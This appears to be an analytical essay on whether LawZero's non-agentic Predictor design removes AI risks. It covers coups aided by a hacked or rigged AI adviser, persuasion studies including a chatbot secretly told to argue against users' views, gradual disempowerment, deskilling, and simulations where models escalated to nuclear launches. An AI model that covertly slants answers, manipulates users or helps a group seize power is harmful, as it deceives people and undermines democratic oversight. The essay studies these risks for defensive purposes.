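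If AI can't act, human engineers have to build the system, and any of them might reveal the group's plan. The finished system also can't surround a parliament on command, but it can still give slanted answers.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety proof doesn't cover a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged to steer events towards harm. Even then, training would work as LawZero intends and the Predictor's answers would be honest in LawZero's sense, but they would serve whoever had chosen the data.

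The list of trusted sources is an obvious target for tampering. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would decide whether to count each database as verified, without checking every statement in it. Suppose a ruling party has falsified an election, and an insider marks the election commission's results as verified. The official count would then enter the data as fact, and a judge who asked whether the party stole the election would get a confident no. If the Predictor instead treated the count as a claim, it could weigh it against polls and observers' reports. If it started from even odds and this evidence was four times as likely under fraud as under an honest count, it would estimate an 80% chance of fraud.

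A rigged dataset is a cruder tool than a loyal AI agent. The group using it can't redirect it when the plan changes, and auditors can find the evidence in the list of sources if the operator lets them see it.

Plotters who control the AI's answers directly have more flexibility. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and it tells every officer that the coup has broad support and is almost complete. The coup succeeds because the officers don't resist. The plotters need human soldiers to occupy the buildings, but the AI only has to give advice.

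The adviser might not have to lie. Suppose that if officers hear the coup has less than a 50% chance of success, they resist, and it succeeds 5% of the time. If they hear a higher figure, most stay out of the way, and it succeeds 90% of the time. As in the bank run, both 5% and 90% are correct forecasts once the officers have heard them. LawZero's Scaffold is supposed to choose the less harmful forecast, but the people who control the Scaffold can change how it chooses.

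Forethought recommends that armies get their AI from several independent providers. That would help here, because an officer who got an estimate of 90% from one AI adviser and 5% from another would have good reason to doubt both.

### Exclusive access to the best answers

Forethought expects few people or organizations to control the strongest AI. Training costs keep rising, governments may merge the leading projects, and companies hold back their most dangerous models. Once AI can do the research, a company's leaders can also dismiss the researchers, who would otherwise have had access to its best models. A non-agentic design weakens only the last of these causes, because a company that still needs its researchers has to let them use those models.

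Someone who gets better answers than everyone else can combine many small advantages into a large one. Suppose a president who wants to escape the limits on his power needs ten things to go his way, such as court rulings, appointments and close votes. If he has a 70% chance each time, he has a 3% chance of getting all ten. If advice from an AI that only he can use raises each chance to 85%, his chance of getting all ten rises to 20%, although none of the ten decisions looks like a coup. He can also ask the AI which legal loopholes his opponents have missed, and when they will be too divided to respond.

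An AI's ability to design weapons gives a small group less of an advantage if the AI can't also act. In Forethought's most extreme scenario, the head of an AI company orders robots to manufacture thousands of tiny drones, which then attack officials and patrol the capital. A system that only answers questions could supply the design, but people would have to buy the parts, run the factory and keep the secret. A head of state could get the drones more easily by ordering them openly for national defence and assigning them to a personal guard. He would still need people to operate them, but fewer if the weapons were better.

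### Persuasion by conversation and by written text

A ruler who can change people's minds needs less force. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. AI changed their ratings by more than every group of people did:

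| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |

AI won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

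In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. AI's effect in the policy conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

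The AI in these experiments behaved like an agent, because it chose each reply to move someone towards a fixed view. To get the same result from an answering system, a person would have to request each reply and send it. Ten million conversations of 14 minutes would take 2.3 million hours, which is a year of full-time work for about 1,200 people, any of whom could expose the campaign.

A written message needs almost no staff and keeps much of the persuasive effect of a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some participants read a 200-word message by an AI model while others talked with the model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect. Adapting the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average,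 so a campaign loses little by sending everyone the same text.

The 2025 experiments also tested a method that would suit a non-agentic system. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, generated at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but it added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models. A Predictor could rate a dozen drafts of a leaflet in the same way, and a campaign could print the one with the highest rating. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

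Survey experiments ensure that people see an argument they might miss in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After four weeks, they secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

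Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. On a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, that came to about one percentage point of support, too little to distinguish from zero. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers measured that effect right after the conversation, so some of it would probably have faded.

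The secret campaign had few chances to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, users of the campaign's chatbot rated theirs as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

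This is reassuring about companies that might quietly slant their assistants, agentic or not, but less so about a government that doesn't need to hide. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instruction mild, and their users could have gone elsewhere. A ruler who controls television and schools can repeat a message for years and punish anyone who publishes a reply, and AI could write all of the material without conversing with anyone.

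### Bengio's treaty

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a dictatorship built on AI is "probably even more likely" than loss of control, because he now sees a way to prevent unintended loss of control. His ranking depends on confidence in his own design, so anyone who doubts that C_bad is small has less reason to accept the ranking. He also expects such a dictatorship to be harder to remove than the fascist and Soviet ones, which had no comparable technology for finding opponents and shaping opinion.

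He concludes that technical safety isn't enough and proposes a treaty. In its simplest form, countries that develop advanced AI would agree to three terms:

- They develop it safely, with Scientist AI or another method that offers strong assurances.
- They don't use it to dominate others, whether economically, politically or militarily.
- They share the benefits, because he thinks the world would otherwise be unstable.

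A coalition of perhaps ten governments would make the main decisions together, so that one bad member couldn't take all the power. Bengio wants research on ways to verify compliance, possibly through changes to AI hardware, so that countries such as the United States and China could sign an agreement without trusting each other.

Wiblin objected that the coalition might oppress everyone outside it, that one member might seize control of it, or that its leaders might turn on their own citizens. He added that a company at least doesn't have an army yet. Bengio answered that the coalition should start with democracies that make clear commitments and later grow to include the whole world, though he didn't claim this was certain to work.

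A non-agentic design would make the first term easier to meet but would help little with the second. Inspectors can check how a developer trained a system and what it is connected to. But they would have to read the questions a government asks the system to find out whether it is being used to cure a disease or to bankrupt a neighbouring country, and few governments would let them.

### Would sharing the tools spread power?

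The same tools could make a coup harder if enough people had them. Forethought argues that a small group would struggle to take over a country where everyone had powerful AI, because others could keep the group in check. It recommends sharing general advice and strategy with the public. If that is too dangerous, it recommends at least giving access to legislators, auditors and many people inside AI companies, while governments closely supervise weapons research. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

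A policy of wide access suits non-agentic AI better than agents, because more users don't mean more systems that could take over by themselves. Wide access still carries risks, since some users would build wrappers that turn the AI into an agent, and a few would ask for help with an attack.

Sharing access to the Predictor works best against an advantage in strategy. If the president's opponents can ask it which loopholes he is likely to use, they can close some of them, and his chance of success at each of the ten steps falls back towards 70%. Sharing does much less against surveillance. If both sides ask who is organising the next protest, only the government learns anything new, and only the government has the police, the tax records and the data from phone companies.

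## How dependence on AI advice can weaken human control

An excellent AI adviser that everyone can question gives nobody much of an advantage, but people may all come to depend on it. That dependence can weaken human control even if the adviser is honest, has no goals and never acts.

Suppose a bank's AI recommends which small loans to grant, and loan officers make the decisions. At first the officers check every recommendation. The AI proves right more often than they are, so they check fewer. Officers who stop practising get worse at judging loans, and new recruits never learn how. Rival banks that have dropped the checks lend faster and charge less, so this bank drops its checks too. Ten years later an officer still signs every loan, but nobody at the bank can tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

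### Why a sensible bank stops checking

Suppose a wrong recommendation costs the bank $1,000 on average. A check costs $30 in an officer's time and catches 60% of errors. While the AI is wrong about 10% of loans, each check saves an average of $60, so it is worth doing. If a better version is wrong about only 1%, each check saves an average of only $6, so the bank loses $24 on it. A manager who then ends the checks raises profits, and the bank still makes fewer bad loans than before.

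Deferring is reasonable for the officers too, and becomes more so as they lose skill. If the AI judges 99% of loans correctly, an officer judges 90% correctly and their mistakes are independent, the AI is right in 92% of their disagreements. If lack of practice lowers the officer's accuracy to 70%, the AI is right in 98% of them.

The same reasoning goes badly wrong when one error could do enormous damage. Suppose an AI advises a chemical plant, and one recommendation in a million would cause a $1 billion explosion. A check that catches 60% of such errors is worth $600 per recommendation. But after 100,000 recommendations there is a 90% chance that nothing has exploded, in which case checking will look like a waste of money to anyone reading the plant's records.

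Competition can also weaken human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, and perhaps to go out of business. They also expect people to stop investing in a skill before AI has taken it over. A student who thinks banks will soon rely on AI has little reason to spend years learning to judge loans.

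### Do people check what an AI tells them?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight. Those with a mostly reliable automated aid missed many more of the events the aid failed to flag than those who had only the instruments.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three 2026 experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that tempt them towards a wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly varied. Good advice made them more accurate, while bad advice made them less accurate than people who had no AI. Consulting the assistant raised their confidence even when it misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", and neither payment for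 correct answers nor time pressure eliminated it.

A later paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), tested whether people would admit ignorance on questions that its AI model almost always got wrong. People who saw the model's advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even though the researchers rewarded accuracy.

These experiments were short and had low stakes, and a loan officer with a career to protect might be more careful. But they show that people can follow bad advice without any pressure from an employer or a rival.

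Whether people also lose the skill may depend on how much of the thinking they hand over. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained, while calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had caused no such decline. The paper attributes the difference to calculators doing only the arithmetic, so students still have to work out what to calculate.

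By that reasoning, LawZero's Predictor could be either kind of tool, depending on what it is asked. A loan officer who asks how likely a customer's industry is to shrink still has to decide what that means for the loan, but one who asks only whether the customer will repay leaves the whole judgement to the Predictor.

### What happened to the doctors

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

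Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians and found only this study. It also notes that the study was not randomized, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

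A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
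| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI were 0.69 times the odds before (interval 0.53 to 0.89). A modest loss of skill would fit both results, so the studies conflict less than they seem to. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

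Both studies involved doctors who had learned to work unaided and then used AI for a limited time. The loss would be more serious among doctors who trained with AI from the start, but neither study could measure that. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) warns that people might gradually lose both the skill and the motivation to weigh evidence. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about the effects of years of use.

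### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, the unplanned influence disappears and the deliberate influence weakens.

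About 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and companies might find it more profitable to serve other customers, including businesses run by AI.

In the past, a community that adopted a harmful belief tended to fail, and the belief died with it, which limited how far such beliefs could spread. If AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, a harmful idea could keep spreading even as the people who believe it do badly.

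Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with oil states, which need less tax from their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Laws could also become so complicated that citizens need AI to understand them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one healthy institution to correct another can shift the problem elsewhere. If people lose their jobs to AI and the government pays them an income instead, they survive, but they now depend on the government they are supposed to control. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable while their decisions matter less and less. In the extreme case, they can't afford food, land or energy because AI businesses outbid them. No AI has to plan any of this, and each system may do exactly what its owner asked.

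### How much of this needs AI that acts?

Much of the argument assumes that AI does the work. If AI only answers questions, some of the steps become much harder:

| Step in the argument | With AI that only answers questions |
|---|---|
| Companies replace builders, drivers and carers | Blocked |
| Companies replace office workers | Partly possible, since fewer people can do the same work |
| Managers follow AI on hiring and investment | Possible |
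| AI writes most news and entertainment | Possible, if people publish it |
| Politicians rely on AI to choose and draft laws | Possible |
| Governments stop needing workers' taxes | Mostly blocked |
| Governments stop needing soldiers and police | Mostly blocked |

If people still build the houses, grow the food and staff the army, a society has to keep most of them fed and reasonably willing to cooperate. That rules out the extreme case as long as nobody builds agents.

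AI that only gives advice can still weaken human control. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make every decision but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. A parliament could become this dependent on a system that has no goals and can only display answers on a screen. Voters could still remove the politicians, but their replacements would probably rely on the same system for advice.

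### Three doubts about the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to let a better and well-meaning decision-maker take over could be a grave mistake. The bank example gives this some support, because customers got fairer decisions after the officers stopped interfering. But the response assumes that the AI shares people's aims. The Predictor has no aims, so somebody still has to decide which outcomes are worth having, and even a perfectly accurate forecast won't help people who have lost the habit of thinking about that.

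The same response gives reasons to doubt that everyone could lose power. Even if wages vanish, income would still go to the humans who own land and companies. Presidents and company heads don't want to lose control, and they could ask a truthful AI whether they are about to. It is therefore more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. The response includes a guess that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

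An honest Predictor would strengthen this reply by supplying the warning it depends on, but a warning isn't enough by itself. Governments have had good forecasts of climate change for decades and have still done less than the forecasts warranted, partly because each country pays for its own restraint while everyone shares the benefit. The reply also describes a world where the warnings fail because most people come to prefer AI that plays down the danger and distrust anyone whose AI doesn't.

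Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios show societies drifting towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the drift but omit feedback that slows it, such as political movements, conflict and people's dislike of being pushed. In the historian Alex Roland's image, technology opens a door that people can choose whether to go through.

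This objection is strongest where the harm is easy to see, as when workers lose their jobs to AI, because they know what has happened and can organise. It is weaker when loan officers lose their judgement, because they still have their jobs and their results look better than ever, which leaves much less to protest about.

### One mistake in a thousand institutions

An honest adviser can still be wrong, and if many institutions depend on the same one, a single error can mislead them all. Suppose 1,000 banks each ask an adviser whether house prices could fall across the country, and each adviser has a 1% chance of giving a badly wrong answer. If the advisers' errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 banks get badly wrong answers is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, but if the banks all share one adviser, the chance is 1%.

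An average of ten banks fail whether they use independent advisers or share one. With independent advisers, there will nearly always be between one and 20 failures, and the other banks can take over the customers. With a shared adviser, there are usually no failures, but occasionally all 1,000 banks fail at once. If each bank asks 100 separate questions of this importance, there is a 63% chance that the shared adviser will cause all the banks to fail together at least once.

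Something similar has happened without modern AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks and investors relied on credit ratings from a few agencies, whose models underestimated how likely house prices were to fall in many places at once.

Splitting the banks among several advisers makes it less likely that every bank fails, but more likely that some do. With five independent advisers serving 200 banks each, the chance that all 1,000 fail falls to one in ten billion, while the chance that at least 200 fail rises to 4.9%.

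Real advisers would not be independent, however, because their developers train them on much the same text. Scientist AI could make this worse, because two companies that started from the same prior, data and class of models and trained their Predictors perfectly would sell identical advice, including identical mistakes. To get advisers that fail at different times, somebody would have to choose different data or priors and accept that some are worse than others.

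Offering users several opinions would not solve this if they all came from one model. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues for chatbots that give more than one perspective, and links excessive deference to the single voice most chatbots have now. A second opinion might remind a loan officer to think. But if both opinions come from a model whose training data includes no case of house prices falling everywhere, neither is likely to include that possibility.

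### When the adviser says how sure it is

When a calibrated adviser rates events as 90% likely, they happen nine times in ten. This makes it much better than a chatbot that sounds certain about everything, but it doesn't prevent everyone who relies on the adviser from being wrong at the same time. A perfectly calibrated adviser that gives 1,000 banks the same answer with 99% confidence can still mislead all 1,000 of them in one case out of 100.

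A regulator could make better use of the same honest Predictor by asking how likely all the banks are to fail together. The Predictor should answer 1%, and the regulator could then require the banks to hold more money in reserve. A single bank has little reason to ask this, since it would pay for the reserves while its rivals did not.

The adviser could also decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and the rest are hard. If the adviser gets 0.1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones wrong, its overall error rate is about 1%. If it declines to answer the hard ones, its error rate on the questions it does answer falls to 0.1%.

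But somebody then has to answer the hard questions. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that machines take over the routine work and leave people the difficult cases, while depriving them of practice. A loan officer who hasn't judged an ordinary loan for ten years would have to judge the hardest 10% of applications. The officer might also ask another company's AI, which may be less reliable at expressing doubt.

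Abstention therefore works best when people keep practising. Pilots use simulators to train for failures, and a bank could have loan officers judge a tenth of applications before seeing the AI's answer. This practice costs money every year, and the bank may never notice the benefit, so regulators would probably have to require it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir supplies the US military with the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Senior US officials said the military used it in the 2026 war on Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). People approve the strikes, so Maven's role is advisory, although it is not the kind of non-agentic AI that LawZero proposes.

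The Iran war began on 28 February, and American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. One strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the total at 182.

Most accounts agree that the US military had out-of-date intelligence and mistook the school for part of a Revolutionary Guard base, but they disagree about what AI contributed. In March, former officials and others told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that human analysts had put the base on a target list long before the war. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school. His sources thought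 AI would probably have avoided this mistake.

Later reports describe warnings that people missed or ignored. The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was lost between systems that didn't share data (cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). Three sources told CNN that the targeting software repeatedly prompted officials to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the prompts for "expediency" (cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

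Other reports describe a larger role for AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed reliance on Palantir's AI for the strike, together with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

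News reports also differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Nobody outside it knows whether Maven ranked the school as a priority, how long anyone looked at the file, or whether a reviewer who had doubts could have stopped the strike. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI advice causes such errors. People have also made them without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

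If CNN's sources are right, the software had flagged that its information might be out of date, much as an honest Predictor would, and people in a hurry went ahead anyway. Calibrated advice is useful only if someone has the time and authority to act on the uncertainty it reports.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time people have to review each target is "exceedingly small". He also thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards winning, which the targeting software doesn't assess. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, was less concerned about whether a human or a machine decides. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

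### What counts as human control?

Governments have promised to keep people in charge of such decisions. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its own account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke.

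The strike on Minab may well have met that standard. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. But a rule that a person must approve each strike can be met by someone who has no information beyond what the software provides and only a few seconds to decide.

Institutions can measure whether human approval of AI advice is more than a formality. Airport security software sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a harmless bag to test whether the screener notices. A bank could similarly mix 100 bad recommendations a year in with the real ones. If its officers caught 70, their approval would be a real safeguard, but if they caught five, the bank would know, without waiting for a real error, that it had no safeguard. An army could run the same test in exercises, where a mistake would not kill anyone.

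Kulveit and colleagues suggest a broader measure, the share of companies' major decisions that AI mostly makes. That would be harder to calculate because a manager who always agrees with the AI may believe the decisions are his own.

### Advice in a nuclear crisis

Leaders making nuclear decisions face huge stakes with very little time and almost no experience. A president warned of incoming missiles might have ten minutes or less to respond, which leaves no time to examine an adviser's reasoning.

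Research so far has mostly tested language models as decision-makers. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of five models run simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne had three newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing. These results are a good reason not to put today's models in charge, but they are weaker evidence about a system that only estimates probabilities, or about how a frightened president would use one.

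Accurate probability estimates could sometimes prevent a disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm raises that chance to only about 0.1%. A calibrated AI adviser would report that figure, which might help an officer with less nerve than Petrov reach the same judgment.

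But suppose the alarm comes in the middle of a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is already 1%. The same alarm then raises that chance to 91%. The new estimate depends almost entirely on the starting figure, which no data can confirm because no country has ever attacked a nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Even if the adviser's record on every other question was excellent, nobody could check whether it was calibrated on this one. A leader who had learned to trust it elsewhere would probably trust it here too, and could start the war by acting on the 91% figure, just as a forecast of a bank run can start the run.

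The designers could have the system refuse to estimate the chance of an attack. The leader would then have to rely on the generals, who may have used the same system to prepare their briefing.

### Could people recover?

Most failures of shared advice would be survivable. If banks collapse together, governments can rescue them, as in 2008. A wrong medical recommendation that every hospital followed could kill a great many people, but doctors would eventually notice the deaths and stop following it. Nuclear war is the clearest exception, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

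People can also recover lost skills, though slowly. If a profession with 40-year careers stopped teaching people to work unaided, about a quarter of its members would lack the skill after 10 years and all of them after 40. The textbooks and old cases would remain, and the Predictor could help people relearn. A country that discovered the problem early might need 10 or 15 years to train a new generation of surgeons or engineers. It would be much worse off if the Predictor suddenly failed or an enemy cut off access to it.

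Dependence on advice alone seems unlikely to disempower humanity permanently, because people still do the work and can refuse to do it. But it could lead them into a decision they can't reverse, and the most worrying is the release of a powerful agent. LawZero hopes that Scientist AI will help researchers build safer superhuman systems, and those researchers may ask it whether a new agent is safe. If the Predictor mistakenly rates an unsafe agent as safe, even without any deception, and nobody involved can still judge the answer, requiring human approval will not prevent the release.
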